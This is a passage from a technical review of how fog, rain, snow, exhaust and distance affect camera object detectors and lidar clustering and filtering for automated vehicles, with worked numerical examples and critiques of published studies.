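| Fog, V = 30 m | 10 m | 0.89 | 0.99 |
| Fog, V = 10 m | 10 m | 0.83 | 0.98 |

The last row is surprising because both detectors found the dummy with high scores, although only 5% of its contrast is left at that distance. At 10 m a person fills a large part of the image, and the detectors apparently need little contrast to find a large outline. Visibility also varied across the hall, so the air between camera and dummy may have been clearer than the meter showed. Even so, the result makes it more plausible that moderate fog in the ACDC images did little harm to the detection of nearby cars.

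Fadl and colleagues found that rain began to make detection harder at a distance of about 30 m. At 80 mm per hour, a cloudburst rate, YOLO11x stopped detecting the dummy somewhere between 40 and 50 m.

This test comes closest to measuring a usable range because it records distance and weather together. But it covers only one motionless dummy, and its results don't include how many frames contained a detection or how many false detections appeared elsewhere in the image.

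### Photographs of extreme weather

Chen and colleagues collected XWOD, a dataset of 10,010 real photographs and video frames of traffic in rain, snow, fog, haze or dust, floods, tornadoes and wildfires. Unlike Mahin and colleagues, they trained their detectors on bad-weather images. YOLO11m still reached an mAP50 of only 0.23 in fog, compared with 0.60 in rain and 0.38 in snow. Its recall in fog was 0.22.

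This reverses the ACDC result, in which fog was the mildest condition. One reason may be that the XWOD fog is denser, though nobody measured its visibility either. Another possible reason is that the detector had few foggy images to learn from, since only 306 of the photographs, about 3% of the collection, show fog. Those images contain roughly nine motorcycles and four bicycles, and only some of these are in the test set, so missing a couple of bicycles could lower the fog score considerably.

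The scores also leave out the hardest objects, because the annotators drew boxes only around objects that a person could confidently recognise and skipped heavily obscured silhouettes. If fog hid a pedestrian from the annotators, failing to detect her does not count as a miss, even though a vehicle could still hit her.

XWOD recently compared several YOLO versions, including YOLO26. The medium YOLOv8 had the highest mAP50 at 0.547, compared with 0.540 for the best YOLO26 and 0.538 for the best YOLO11. Larger models did not reliably score higher, although they do on COCO. These differences are too small to rank the models, but they give no reason to expect a newer or larger YOLO model to solve the problem of bad weather.

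### Why the tests rank detectors differently

DETR came last on ACDC but outperformed YOLO11x in the test hall, and the two studies used different versions of it. Mahin and colleagues trained theirs for 100 epochs (passes through the data) with the same learning rate as the YOLO models. It reached an mAP50 of only 0.28 even in clear weather, which suggests that the shared settings suited it badly. Fadl and colleagues used a version already trained on COCO.

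Using the same 0.5 confidence threshold for both detectors in the test hall also favoured DETR, which generally gives higher scores. In dry air, DETR scored the dummy at 0.97 and YOLO11x scored it at 0.72. Mahin and colleagues found that DETR's scores matched how often it was right far less closely. In heavy rain, YOLO11x may still have produced a box around the dummy but scored it just below the threshold.

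Faster R-CNN ranked first in two of the tests, but the tests measured different things. Mahin and colleagues compared its boxes with hand-drawn ones and reported the share of its clear-weather accuracy that remained. Pettersen and Zhu compared each detector only with its own output on the unaltered photograph, and counted only the object it recognised best. A detector can therefore pass their test if it mistakes a truck for a car in both clear weather and fog, or if it still finds a large car in the foreground but no longer detects any of the pedestrians behind it.

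Software that simulates bad weather can apply exactly the same change to thousands of scenes, but it may leave out noise, glare or water on the lens. A weather chamber has real droplets and known visibility, but it holds only a few objects and is less than 100 m long. Road images contain the full mixture of conditions, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of any one. An engineer choosing a detector would therefore need to test the exact trained weights and score threshold that the vehicle will use, preferably on the same scenes with and without measured bad weather.

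### Training on bad weather

The most direct remedy is to include bad weather in the training images. Pouladi, Ahsani and colleagues (2026) tested this on images of small drones in the sky in *A Task-Driven Evaluation of UAV Detection and Tracking under Synthetic Fog*. They used a neural network to estimate depth across each image and Koschmieder's law to add fog at five densities. They trained three sizes of YOLO11 on sets in which 0%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 100% of the images were foggy.

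The models trained only on clear images lost recall rapidly as the fog thickened, while their precision stayed fairly stable. Most of the additional errors were misses, as they were for people at night on ACDC. Training on foggy images greatly reduced this loss in all three models. Most of the gain came from including some foggy images, and the exact proportion mattered less.

The test probably favours fog training, because the same software produced the fog for both training and testing. Real fog varies in ways the software does not reproduce. The depth estimates are also only relative, so the five densities do not correspond to any visibility in metres.

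Tests on real traffic images show smaller gains. Gupta and colleagues trained YOLOv5 on BDD100K images of clear and overcast weather and then added either real or artificial fog, rain and snow. They tested the models on DAWN, a set of 1,000 real bad-weather photographs. With their stronger set of general image changes, such as shifted colours and blurring, the mAP values were:

| Weather added to training | Clear | Fog | Rain | Snow |
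|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.482 | 0.519 | 0.506 | 0.487 |
| Real images | 0.484 | 0.523 | 0.474 | 0.509 |
| Artificial, by style transfer | 0.480 | 0.521 | 0.512 | 0.498 |

Style transfer repaints a clear photograph to look like one taken in bad weather. Gupta and colleagues conclude that real all-weather images work best, but in their table this holds only for snow and, by a tiny margin, fog. In rain, the real images lowered mAP by 3 percentage points. Even the best combination of training images and image changes improved on the most basic model by less than 4 points in any weather. In clear weather, none of these additions lowered mAP by more than a fraction of a point.

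Training on a larger and more varied set of images may help more. When Chen and colleagues trained YOLOv8m on XWOD and tested it on DAWN without further training, it reached an mAP50 of 0.60, compared with a published baseline of 0.33. On RTTS, a set of real hazy street scenes from China, it reached 0.63, compared with 0.40. The baselines used other detectors and other training data, so Chen and colleagues do not attribute the whole difference to their images.

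More training on bad weather does not always help. Pettersen and Zhu also tested four versions of a cone detector from the Oxford Brookes University racing team. Training on artificial weather raised its average first-failure result from 83.9% to 89.6%, and its result in sun flare from 65% to 92.5%. Two further rounds of training brought no overall gain. In snow, every retrained version did worse than the original, which scored 72.4%, while the best retrained version scored 69.7%.

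Domain adaptation is an alternative for teams that have foggy images but no hand-drawn boxes for them. In one version, a classifier learns to tell clear images from foggy ones using the detector's internal features, while the detector learns to make those features too similar for the classifier to separate. In another, a slowly updated copy of the detector labels the foggy images and the detector trains on those labels, so it can learn to miss the same objects that the copy misses.

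It is harder to say how much domain adaptation improves on ordinary training with foggy images. Mahin and colleagues deliberately excluded it to measure detectors unaided, and Gupta and colleagues did not include it in their comparison. Pouladi and colleagues report a benefit in fog from Foggy Drone Teacher, a domain-adapted drone detector, but note that its test images appear to contain only one fog setting.

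### Removing the fog before detection

Dehazing software tries to restore the clear image before the detector processes it. In its simplest form it solves Koschmieder's law for the object's clear-air brightness:

J = (I − A·(1 − t)) / t

Like any contrast stretching, this also amplifies image noise, and it adds no new information about the pedestrian. It can still help a detector trained only on clear images, because it makes the foggy image look more like its training images.

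The software also has to estimate t and A from the image, and an error can damage a clear picture. If it estimates t = 0.9 and a fog brightness of 200 on a clear day, it subtracts 20 from every pixel and then divides by 0.9. The pedestrian's coat, which has a brightness of 20, becomes black, and any darker detail disappears.

In *From Fog to Failure*, Kumar and Chadha (2025) describe a system in which a small detector picks out regions that may contain objects, a dehazing network enhances those regions, and a larger detector examines the result. The system worked well in fog but unexpectedly did worse on clear images. Most vehicles drive mainly in clear air, so even a small loss there could outweigh the benefit in fog if dehazing runs all the time. Kumar and Chadha recommend applying it selectively.

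Dehazing often fails to help detectors in fog. Gupta and colleagues tried six dehazing methods on real foggy images with a YOLOv5 model that had not been trained on bad-weather images. Without dehazing, mAP was 0.506. The best method raised it to 0.508, and the other five lowered it, one of them to 0.273. All seven methods for removing rain lowered mAP, as did three of the four for removing snow.

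One rain-removal method lowered mAP slightly but raised recall from 0.74 to 0.80 with almost no change in precision, a trade-off that a team building a driving system might accept.

Newer results on drone images also vary by dehazing method. *Remote Sensing Image Dehazing* (2026), a review of aerial dehazing methods, reports that two weaker dehazers reduced average precision by 3 to 8 points on hazy drone images. A detector trained on dehazed images had fewer misses and false detections than one trained on clear images, which suggests that a team using dehazing software should train its detector on that software's output.

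Pouladi and colleagues compared dehazing directly with fog training. In the clear-trained models, dehazing recovered part of the lost accuracy at moderate and high fog densities. In the fog-trained models it added little and sometimes did harm. One of their drone videos shows how much the effect can vary. The table gives tracking accuracy in the heaviest fog, where 1 means no errors and each miss, phantom or confusion between objects lowers the score:

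| Detector | Training images | Foggy video | Dehazed video |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLO11n | Clear only | 0.00 | 0.28 |
| YOLO11n | Half foggy | 0.57 | 0.66 |
| YOLO11n | All foggy | 0.58 | 0.49 |
| YOLO11s | Clear only | 0.00 | 0.64 |
| YOLO11s | Half foggy | 0.58 | 0.11 |

Fog training helped both models and required no extra processing on the vehicle. Dehazing greatly improved detection by the clear-trained YOLO11s but left the fog-trained version detecting almost nothing. These results come from a single video, so the size of the effects is uncertain.

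*ADAM-Dehaze* (2025) describes a system that estimates haze density and then selects a light, moderate or complex dehazing network. It reports higher mAP on artificial fog and the real haze of RTTS, especially in heavy fog, and a shorter average processing time. Selecting the network by haze density could limit the harm to clear images, if the system recognises clear air. It might misclassify a pale sky or a snow-covered road as haze and alter images that needed no correction.

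## How lidar clustering works and how weather corrupts it

A lidar clustering algorithm groups points using a few settings that an engineer chooses by hand, mainly a distance threshold and a minimum number of points. It has no learned parameters, so engineers can't retrain it for fog as they can a camera detector. Settings that work in clear weather may cause it to report falling snow as obstacles, or to miss a pedestrian when fog has removed most of her echoes.

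### Cropping and ground removal

The software first discards points it does not need. The *Point cloud pre-processing design* for Autoware, an open-source driving stack, gives the default order of steps. For each lidar, the software deletes points on the vehicle's own body and mirrors, corrects for the vehicle's motion, and filters out noise from rain or insects. It then merges the point clouds from all the lidars, crops the result to the height of the vehicle, and removes the ground.

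Some stacks also cluster only the points on the road. Suresh and Narasimhan (2023), in *Lidar based 3D Tracking and State Estimation of Dynamic Objects*, use a map to delete every point outside the drivable area, which leaves far fewer points to cluster. This also deletes the points from a pedestrian waiting on the pavement, so the tracker has no record of her when she steps off the kerb.

The simplest ground removal deletes every point below a fixed height, as *Lisco* (Najdataei, Nikolakopoulos and colleagues, 2017) does in its experiments. This fails on slopes, because a road that climbs at 2% is 40 cm higher at 20 m. Suresh and Narasimhan instead fit a plane with RANSAC, which picks three points at random, computes the plane through them and counts how many other points lie close to it. After many attempts, it keeps the plane with the highest count. Suresh and Narasimhan fit the plane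 only to low points, then return the points that lie off it, mostly from tyres and feet, to the cloud.

*An Efficient Approach to Generate Safe Drivable Space by LiDAR-Camera-HDmap Fusion* (Ning, Alghooneh and colleagues, 2024) divides the road into a grid and fits a separate plane in each cell. The fitting starts next to the vehicle, where the lidar's known height gives a first estimate of the ground, and the result becomes the starting estimate for the other cells. The tolerance is tighter near the vehicle so that the method does not mistake small objects for road.

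Wet roads make all these fits harder. A film of water reflects much of the pulse forwards, away from the lidar, so the lidar records fewer road points, especially far ahead. Published measurements of the effect on ground removal seem to be scarce, but even a small error in the plane can matter. If having fewer points tilts the fitted plane by 1°, it is 35 cm too high or too low at 20 m. Ground removal then deletes a pallet and the pedestrian's lower legs if the plane is too high, or leaves road points above it that can form a phantom object if it is too low.

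Snow changes the road surface, so ground removal based on a fixed height or a single plane can leave a layer of slush in the point cloud as an obstacle. Ning and colleagues designed their grid to keep snow piles in the point cloud because a shuttle needs to avoid them.

### Grouping points by distance

Najdataei and colleagues define Euclidean clustering with two settings. Two points belong together if the distance between them is at most ε, and a group counts as a cluster only if it contains at least minPts points. The version in the Point Cloud Library, a widely used software collection, works as follows:

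1. Start a list with any point that the algorithm has not yet processed.
2. Add every point within ε of it, then every point within ε of those, until the list stops growing.
3. If the list contains at least minPts points, report it as a cluster. Otherwise treat its points as noise.
4. Repeat with the next unprocessed point.

Two points metres apart can end up in the same cluster if a chain of closely spaced points, such as leftover road points, connects them.

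DBSCAN, a common alternative, applies minPts to each point's surroundings instead of to the finished group. As *Low-complexity Point Cloud Filtering for LiDAR by PCA-based Dimension Reduction* (Duan, Yang and colleagues, 2020) describes, a point with at least minPts points within ε is a core point, and only core points can extend a cluster. Other points can join the edge of a cluster but cannot connect it to anything else.

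### Twelve points by hand

Suppose that twelve points remain after ground removal, seen from above on a snowy day:

| Points | Source | Metres ahead | Metres to the left |
|---|---|---|---|
| P1, P2, P3 | Pedestrian | 20.0 | 0.0, 0.2, 0.4 |
| P4 | Pedestrian | 20.1 | 0.1 |
| S | Snowflake | 20.0 | 0.8 |
| C1, C2, C3 | Parked car | 20.0 | 1.2, 1.4, 1.6 |
| C4 | Parked car | 20.1 | 1.5 |
| F1, F2 | Snowflakes | 4.0, 4.3 | −1.0 |
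| F3 | Snowflake | 4.3 | −0.7 |

Suppose ε is 0.5 m and minPts is 4. Euclidean clustering starts at P1 and adds P2, P3 and P4, which all lie within 0.5 m. It then adds the snowflake S, which is 0.4 m from P3. S is also 0.4 m from C1, so the algorithm adds C1 and then the rest of the car. The result is one cluster of nine points, 1.6 m wide, that includes both the pedestrian and the car. A planner might treat this cluster as a parked vehicle and fail to allow for the pedestrian walking into the road. The algorithm discards the other three snowflakes because their group is smaller than minPts.

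DBSCAN keeps the pedestrian and the car in separate clusters. Only three points, including S itself, lie within 0.5 m of S, so S is not a core point and cannot link the two clusters. S still joins whichever cluster the algorithm reaches first. If that is the pedestrian's cluster, its width doubles from 0.4 to 0.8 m.

Now suppose S drifts away and fog removes P2. The pedestrian has three points left, as many as the snowflakes 4 m ahead. Both algorithms then give the same results:

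| ε | minPts | Pedestrian | Three near snowflakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 m | 4 | Missed | Discarded |
| 0.50 m | 3 | Found | Phantom |
| 0.25 m | 3 | Missed | Discarded |

Lowering minPts detects the pedestrian but also turns the snowflakes into a phantom obstacle right in front of the car. Lowering ε to 0.25 m as well removes the phantom, because the snowflakes are 0.30 m apart, but it splits the pedestrian's three points into a pair and a single point. Setting minPts to 2 at this ε would detect the pair and still discard the snowflakes, but any two snowflakes that drifted within 0.25 m of each other would become a phantom. No setting recovers all three of the pedestrian's points without the phantom, because joining them takes an ε of at least 0.32 m, which also joins the snowflakes.

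Real scenes are rarely this evenly matched, but the same conflict occurs whenever weather makes the points from objects sparse and those from droplets dense. Ning and colleagues write that a smaller ε or a larger minPts suppresses precipitation noise but will "inevitably remove points from actual objects". Either change can also split one object into several.

### Default settings and box fitting

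Autoware's clustering package sets ε to 0.7 m and minPts to 10 by default, and it ignores height when measuring the distance between points. A pedestrian at 20 m who returns 35 points in clear air is well above the minimum. If fog or rain removes 26 of those points, the remaining nine are too few to form a cluster, and the pedestrian disappears from the obstacle list even though the lidar still detects her.

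Ignoring height helps keep a person's points in one cluster when the lidar's scan lines are far apart, but it also packs snow points closer together. Yang and Bos (2026), in *Beyond the Snowflakes*, counted between 764 and 19,386 snow points per frame in winter recordings from Michigan. Even 1,000 of them spread over the half-circle within 10 m ahead of the car would give about six per square metre of ground. Each would have about ten others within 0.7 m, and without filtering, most would probably form one enormous cluster.

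The basic version of Autoware's clustering rejects any cluster with more than 1,000 points, so a pedestrian linked to the snow would be discarded with it. Another version first sorts the points into square cells 30 cm wide and clusters the centres of the occupied cells. It then cuts an oversized cluster into sections and keeps them all, which preserves the pedestrian but may leave several phantom objects nearby.

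The last step fits a box to each cluster. Suresh and Narasimhan use the cluster's extreme points as the box's corners, then check its height, width, length and area against the dimensions of real cars. These limits reject many phantoms, but because they are chosen for cars, they also reject people. Autoware also uses the cluster's smallest and largest coordinates when its usual shape fitting fails, with a minimum of 0.1 m per side, according to its *label based euclidean cluster* documentation. Because the outermost points set the size of a box made this way, one snowflake within ε of a person can enlarge the person's box.

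### Fog, spray and exhaust as objects

Most of the false points that weather adds to a lidar scan lie close to the sensor. *IDSOR* (Yan and Bengtsson, 2026) simulated lidar scans in rain and snow and fitted a curve to the distances of the false echoes. According to the curve, the echoes are densest just under 3 m from the lidar, and about 90% lie within 10 m. A phantom obstacle that close is more likely to cause hard braking than one at 50 m.

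Echoes from fog near the sensor can form a cluster. Spray behind a lorry can too, and its cluster may reappear in frame after frame. Clustering alone can't distinguish the spray from a trailer, since both are dense groups of points moving at the speed of traffic.

In cold weather, water vapour in car exhaust condenses into a cloud that reflects laser light. Piroli, Dallabetta and colleagues (2022), in *Robust 3D Object Detection in Cold Weather Conditions*, found that these clouds cause learned lidar detectors to produce ghost objects and misestimate the size and orientation of real ones. Clustering should be at least as vulnerable. The algorithm adds any exhaust points within ε of a car's bumper to the car, which lengthens its box towards the vehicle behind. A cloud that drifts free of the car becomes a separate obstacle.

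*Detection of Condensed Vehicle Gas Exhaust in LiDAR Point Clouds* proposes locating each vehicle's emission area, where exhaust is likely to occur, and checking for exhaust only there. This avoids the need for the large labelled datasets that learned weather detection usually requires, but the software has to find the vehicle before it can find the exhaust.

### Filtering out noise before clustering

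A noise filter tries to remove weather points first, so that ε and minPts can stay at values that suit real objects. Statistical outlier removal (SOR) is the classic example. For each point i, it computes the mean distance d̄ᵢ to its k nearest neighbours. It then takes the mean μ and standard deviation σ of these values over the whole cloud and deletes every point for which:

d̄ᵢ > μ + s·σ

The setting s makes the filter stricter or more lenient, but the threshold is the same at every distance. If the threshold is 0.4 m, the filter keeps snowflakes 0.3 m apart near the car but removes a signpost 40 m away whose points are 0.5 m apart. *DSOR* (2021), by Kurup and Bos, reports this problem in recordings of heavy snow, where SOR left most of the snow and removed important parts of the scene.

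Range-adaptive filters allow for the wider spacing of points on distant surfaces. Dynamic radius outlier removal (DROR) counts each point's neighbours within a radius that grows with distance and deletes points that have too few. Kurup and Bos's filter, DSOR, uses each point's mean distance to its neighbours, as SOR does, but raises the threshold with range. A threshold of 2% of the range, for example, would be 8 cm at 4 m and 80 cm at 40 m, which would remove the snowflakes and keep the signpost. In their tests, DSOR removed more points than DROR at all distances. This was useful within 20 m, where most snow echoes occur. Farther away, more of the deleted points probably belonged to real objects.

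Low-intensity filters use echo strength instead. Snowflakes and raindrops mostly return weak echoes, so the simplest filter deletes every point below a cut-off intensity. Dark, wet clothing also returns weak echoes, and fog weakens them further.

Yan and Bengtsson's filter, IDSOR, combines spacing and intensity. It starts from a global threshold T, like SOR's, and lowers it for faint points at distances where weather echoes are common:

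T(point) = s·T·(1 − α·h), with α = ρ·f(r) / (ρ·f(r) + 1)

Here f(r) is the fitted density of weather echoes at range r, ρ represents the severity of the weather, and h is 1 minus the ratio of the point's intensity to the highest intensity in the scan. With ρ set to 20, α is 0.74 at 3 m and 0.02 at 20 m. For a point with 5% of the highest intensity, the threshold therefore falls by 71% at 3 m but by 2% at 20 m. Because intensity is measured relative to the brightest point, a single reflective road sign can make nearly all clothing count as faint.

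Yan and Bengtsson compared five filters on a sequence of falling snow from the Winter Adverse Driving Dataset (WADS), in which people had labelled each of 170,882 points. Precision here is the share of deleted points that really were snow, and recall is the share of the snow that the filter deleted. The last two columns follow from these figures:

| Filter | Precision | Recall | Snow points left, per 1,000 | Real points deleted per 1,000 snow points |
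|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROR | 0.87 | 0.87 | 130 | 130 |
| DSOR | 0.83 | 0.93 | 70 | 190 |
| DDIOR | 0.47 | 0.97 | 30 | 1,090 |
| IDSOR | 0.91 | 0.93 | 70 | 90 |
| IDSOR, snow distances estimated with DROR | 0.92 | 0.92 | 80 | 80 |

DDIOR, an older filter that also combines distance and intensity, removed almost all the snow but deleted more real points than snow points. Its settings may explain part of that loss of real points, because Yan and Bengtsson tuned the other filters to the data but used DDIOR's published values. They tested their own method on a single sequence, so its small lead over DROR might not hold on other data.

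These figures measure lost points, but the number of lost objects matters more for a vehicle. Deleting ninety points from a wall makes no difference, while deleting ninety from distant pedestrians could push several of them below minPts. Yan and Bengtsson's other test gives some idea of which objects are most affected. They added simulated rain of 50 mm per hour to a real scan of a Swedish level crossing. DSOR and DROR both kept the car and the three pedestrians close by, but DSOR deleted the signal towers entirely and DROR deleted parts of them. IDSOR largely preserved the towers.

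Duan and colleagues found a similar loss in survey data, where a filter that counted neighbours within a radius deleted a street lamp. Their own method filters by clustering and by default treats any cluster of fewer than about 100 points as noise. That threshold may suit a survey of buildings and trees, but on a road it would delete the pedestrian with 35 points.

*Evaluating LiDAR Perception Algorithms for All-Weather Autonomy* (2025), by Gupta, Lilienthal and Andreasson, reports that filters removed only some of the weather noise and had to be tuned for each lidar, application and type of weather. Range-adaptive filters did improve learned object detection.

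A neural network can also label each point as weather or scene, but people must first label examples to train it. *Energy-based Detection of Adverse Weather Effects in LiDAR Data* (2023) attributes the limited research on lidar in bad weather to a shortage of labelled data. An earlier network was trained on recordings from a weather chamber, where the scene stayed still, so nobody had to label moving traffic by hand. The 2023 study trains a network to separate ordinary points from spray, rain, snow and fog, and provides a labelled dataset of spray.

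### Rain filters in Autoware

Autoware's default pipeline includes a rain and insect filter, and engineers can add several others. One of these, the *Polar Voxel Outlier Filter*, divides the space around the lidar into cells half a metre deep and about 1° wide and high. Its default mode needs data that label each echo by type, such as first or last, and treats the first of two echoes as more likely to come from rain, fog or smoke. It classes certain echoes, mostly last echoes, as primary, and keeps a cell only if it contains at least two primary echoes and no more than four others. A simpler mode ignores the labels and keeps any cell with at least two echoes.

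At 20 m, such a cell is 35 cm wide and high. A lidar with beams 0.2° apart horizontally and 1° apart vertically places about five points in it. If fog leaves only one of the five, the filter deletes that one too. Dense spray in front of a pedestrian's legs can also exceed the limit of four, and the filter then deletes any real points in the same cell. Relaxing either limit would let more points from droplets reach the clustering algorithm.

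Autoware's *dual_return_outlier_filter* also uses pairs of echoes to remove rain and fog. Its documentation advises against using it while it is under development, and notes that leaves and plastic netting return double echoes in fine weather.

Autoware's *low_intensity_cluster_filter* runs after clustering to remove false objects caused by raindrops and splashing water. It deletes clusters with an average intensity below 1.0 within 60 m ahead of the vehicle and 20 m to either side. On Autoware's scale, a matt surface that reflects 1% of the light has an intensity of 1. A coat that reflects 5% stays above the limit in clear air, but its intensity could fall below the limit in fog that cuts the return to less than a fifth, if the lidar still detects the coat.

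By default, the filter applies only to clusters of unknown class, not to those labelled as pedestrians, cyclists or vehicles. These labels depend on recognition elsewhere in the stack, so if darkness or rain makes the camera detector miss a pedestrian, her cluster may have no label and the filter can delete it.

None of these filters is designed specifically for exhaust. The low-intensity filter may remove thin exhaust, but a dense plume close to the lidar could return echoes strong enough to pass through the filter.

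### A shuttle bus in the snow

Few researchers have measured how well clustering itself finds objects in bad weather. Most studies count the noise points that a filter removes or test learned detectors. One exception is Ning and colleagues' test of a self-driving shuttle with three 32-line lidars on a 2.7 km ring road at the University of Waterloo in Canada. Their version of DBSCAN adjusts ε and minPts to the spacing of the laser beams at each distance.

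They compared it with three learned lidar detectors on hand-labelled recordings. CenterPoint, the best of the three in heavy snow, had these results:

| Recording | Clustering, objects missed | Clustering, false alarms | CenterPoint, missed at 5% false alarms | CenterPoint, missed at 20% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sun | 0.4% | 0% | 8.6% | 7.2% |
| Light snow | 0.6% | 0.8% | 20.7% | 11.5% |
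| Heavy snow | 1.0% | 1.2% | 28.9% | 18.9% |
| Traffic cones | 3.6% | 0% | 88.0% | 35.4% |

Heavy snow more than doubled the share of objects that clustering missed, but the share stayed close to 1%. In one frame, the learned detectors missed a pedestrian in front of the bus because snow points surrounded her. Clustering found her, which allowed the bus to stop.

The comparison probably overstates the advantage of clustering. Ning and colleagues designed the method for this bus and could choose its settings to suit the route, while the learned detectors were trained on data recorded in good weather. They also used a detailed map to crop the point cloud to the road, which removes many false alarms. The snow recordings cover only three loops of one campus road, and none contains thick fog, which would remove far more of the points on each object.

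They also did not include ordinary DBSCAN with a fixed ε, so the results cannot show how much their adjustments helped. The test does show that a carefully tuned clustering system can keep both misses and phantoms low in real snow, at least on a short, familiar route. It is unknown how the same settings would perform on another road or with another lidar.

### Five learned detectors in heavier snow

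Unlike clustering, learned lidar detectors recognise the shapes of particular classes, much as YOLO does in images. Yang and Bos found that five such detectors became more accurate at detecting cars, the only class they tested, as snowfall increased. They used two winter datasets, WADS-3D (4,100 frames from Michigan, with 30,104 labelled cars) and the Canadian CADC (7,000 frames). They sorted the frames by the number of falling-snow points, which they identified with DSOR followed by a low-intensity filter.

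In both collections, average precision for cars tended to rise from the groups with the least snow to those with the most, mostly because the detectors missed fewer cars. Yang and Bos then removed the falling snow from the test frames and ran the detectors again. On WADS-3D, average precision rose by a further 6.72% on average, so the snowflakes had been lowering it. On CADC, filtering made almost no difference. After filtering, precision still tended to be higher in the snowier groups of both collections.

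Differences between the cars explain much of the trend. Cars in snowier frames had more lidar points on them, with a correlation between snowfall and points per car of 0.82 on WADS-3D and 0.73 on CADC. Cars in the snowier WADS-3D frames were not significantly closer to the sensor. The number of points on a car was also among the best predictors of whether a detector would find it, while snowfall had hardly any predictive value.

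The reason the cars had more points is less certain. Yang and Bos suspect that snow makes a car slightly larger and covers its shiny paint, which can reflect a pulse away from the lidar, with a surface that scatters light in all directions. They cite their own forthcoming measurements of clean and snow-covered vehicles in support. Those measurements may show that the mechanism exists, but not that it caused the trend in WADS-3D or CADC, because the study did not compare snow-covered and clean cars in those frames.

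Other explanations are possible. The snowier drives may have passed more cars in full view, or larger ones. Yang and Bos also sorted frames by the number of snow points rather than their share of the point cloud, so anything that increased the total number of points in a scan would tend to both move it into a snowier group and give its cars more points.

Yang and Bos compared heavy snow with light snow and had no clear-weather group from the same roads, so their study does not show that a lidar detector works better in snow than on a clear day. Their result therefore does not contradict the Waterloo test, in which CenterPoint missed far more objects in snow than in sunshine.

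Yang and Bos attribute the difference in filtering between the two collections to the larger number of snow points in WADS-3D, where the lidar had 64 lines instead of 32. But training could also explain it, because they fine-tuned the detectors on CADC, whereas on WADS-3D they used detectors trained only on clear-weather recordings from Germany. Fine-tuning on data from the Canadian lidar and streets may have made the detectors less sensitive to stray snowflakes.

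The number of points per object should also matter for clustering, where minPts sets an explicit minimum. If settled snow does add points to a parked car, it also makes the car easier to cluster. It isn't known whether snow has the same effect on pedestrians, whom Yang and Bos leave to future work. Snow also has less time to build up on someone who is walking.

The finding that filtering hardly mattered on CADC should not apply to clustering. A learned detector can ignore a group of snowflakes because the group does not look like a car, but a clustering algorithm reports any group of points that satisfies ε and minPts. Without a filter, it would report many of the same snowflakes as obstacles.

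## Distant and partly hidden objects

A distant pedestrian returns fewer lidar points in any weather and appears smaller in the camera image. A parked car or another person may also hide part of her. Both problems compound the effects of fog, rain and darkness, which further weaken the signal from someone who already covers few pixels or returns few echoes.

### How small a pedestrian becomes

An object of height H at distance Z appears fH/Z pixels tall, where f is the camera's focal length in pixels. With f = 1,000, a pedestrian 1.7 m tall and half a metre wide appears about 28 pixels tall and 8 wide at 60 m. If the software shrinks the image from 1,920 to 640 pixels wide for the detector, the pedestrian is only about 9 pixels tall and 3 wide.

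The finest grid in YOLO26 has cells 8 pixels wide, with a candidate position at the centre of each. A box 3 pixels wide and 9 pixels tall always covers the centre of at least one row of cells, but it covers the centre of a column only about 35% of the time, so roughly two out of three such boxes contain no candidate. YOLO26 avoids this problem by enlarging the boxes during training, but this adds no detail to the image.

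Enlarging the network input to 1,280 pixels increases the person's height in the image to 19 pixels, but takes roughly four times as much computation. *A Real-Time Bike-Pedestrian Safety System with Wide-Angle Perception and Evaluation Testbed* (Turkcan, 2026) describes a roadside camera that runs YOLO11x on images of 1,280 by 1,280 pixels in about 21 ms each on an embedded computer.

Lidar points also spread out with distance. If the beams are 0.17° apart horizontally and 0.4° vertically, neighbouring points at 50 m are about 0.15 m apart horizontally and 0.35 m vertically. The number of points on the pedestrian falls with the square of the distance:

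| Distance | Height in camera image | Height at 640-pixel input | Lidar points | Gap between scan lines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 m | 85 px | 28 px | 103 | 0.14 m |
| 40 m | 43 px | 14 px | 26 | 0.28 m |
| 60 m | 28 px | 9 px | 11 | 0.42 m |
| 80 m | 21 px | 7 px | 6 | 0.56 m |
| 100 m | 17 px | 6 px | 4 | 0.70 m |

With Autoware's default minimum of 10 points per cluster, lidar clustering drops a person from the obstacle list beyond about 64 m in clear air. Fog that removes half of the lidar points on that person reduces the distance to about 45 m.

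### Splitting one object into several

A fixed distance threshold ε also fails at long range. Beyond about 72 m, the vertical gap between scan lines exceeds 0.5 m, so Euclidean clustering with ε = 0.5 m no longer joins a point to the one above it. At 80 m, the back of a lorry 2.5 m wide and 3 m tall returns about five lines of ten points. If minPts is 10, the algorithm splits the lorry into five flat, stacked objects. The pedestrian's three lines have only two points each, too few to form a cluster.

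Coarser lidars have this problem much closer to the vehicle. *OneShot Global Localization* (2020) reports that Euclidean clustering often fails on sparse scans, which may have as few as 16 lines. If those lines cover 30°, they are 2° apart, so the gap between them reaches 0.5 m at a range of only 14 m.

Autoware ignores height when it clusters lidar points, which avoids this kind of split but can join a pedestrian to a branch above her head. *LiDAR and Camera Detection Fusion* (2018) describes an industrial collision-avoidance system that also ignores height when it clusters points from reflective beacons.

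Objects in the foreground can also split the lidar points of objects behind them. A tree trunk 0.3 m wide at 10 m hides a strip 0.6 m wide on a car at 20 m. With ε = 0.5 m, the visible parts on either side of the trunk become two clusters.

### Merging a pedestrian with a parked car

A larger ε prevents some of these splits but merges objects that are close together. Najdataei and colleagues tested values from 0.1 to 1 m and describe this trade-off.

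For example, a pedestrian might step into the road 0.4 m from the back of a parked car. With ε = 0.5 m, the two form one cluster. At 40 m she contributes about 26 points, and the back of the car, 1.8 m wide and 1.4 m tall, contributes about 76. If she walks at 1.4 m/s, the average position of the cluster's points moves at only 0.36 m/s. A tracker that follows this average would estimate her speed at about a quarter of its true value, and the planner might treat her as part of a stationary car.

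### Adapting the settings to distance

Ning and colleagues, who tested the Waterloo shuttle, adjust both DBSCAN settings to the spacing of the beams. They first thin the point cloud to about one point per cube of side Δd. They then choose the smallest object width w_min and height h_min that the system should detect. For horizontal beam spacing Δφ and vertical spacing Δα, both in radians, the settings at distance s are:

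N_pl = floor(w_min / Δd)

ε(s) = max(w_min, N_pl·Δφ·s)

N_s(s) = max(1, floor(h_min / max(s·Δα, Δd)))

minPts(s) = N_s(s)·N_pl

N_pl is a target number of points per scan line, and N_s is the number of scan lines that should hit the smallest object. Suppose w_min is 0.5 m, h_min is 0.8 m and Δd is 0.1 m. N_pl is then 5, and the example lidar gives:

| Distance | ε | minPts | Pedestrian's points after thinning |
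|---|---|---|---|
| 20 m | 0.50 m | 25 | 60 |
| 50 m | 0.74 m | 10 | 16 |
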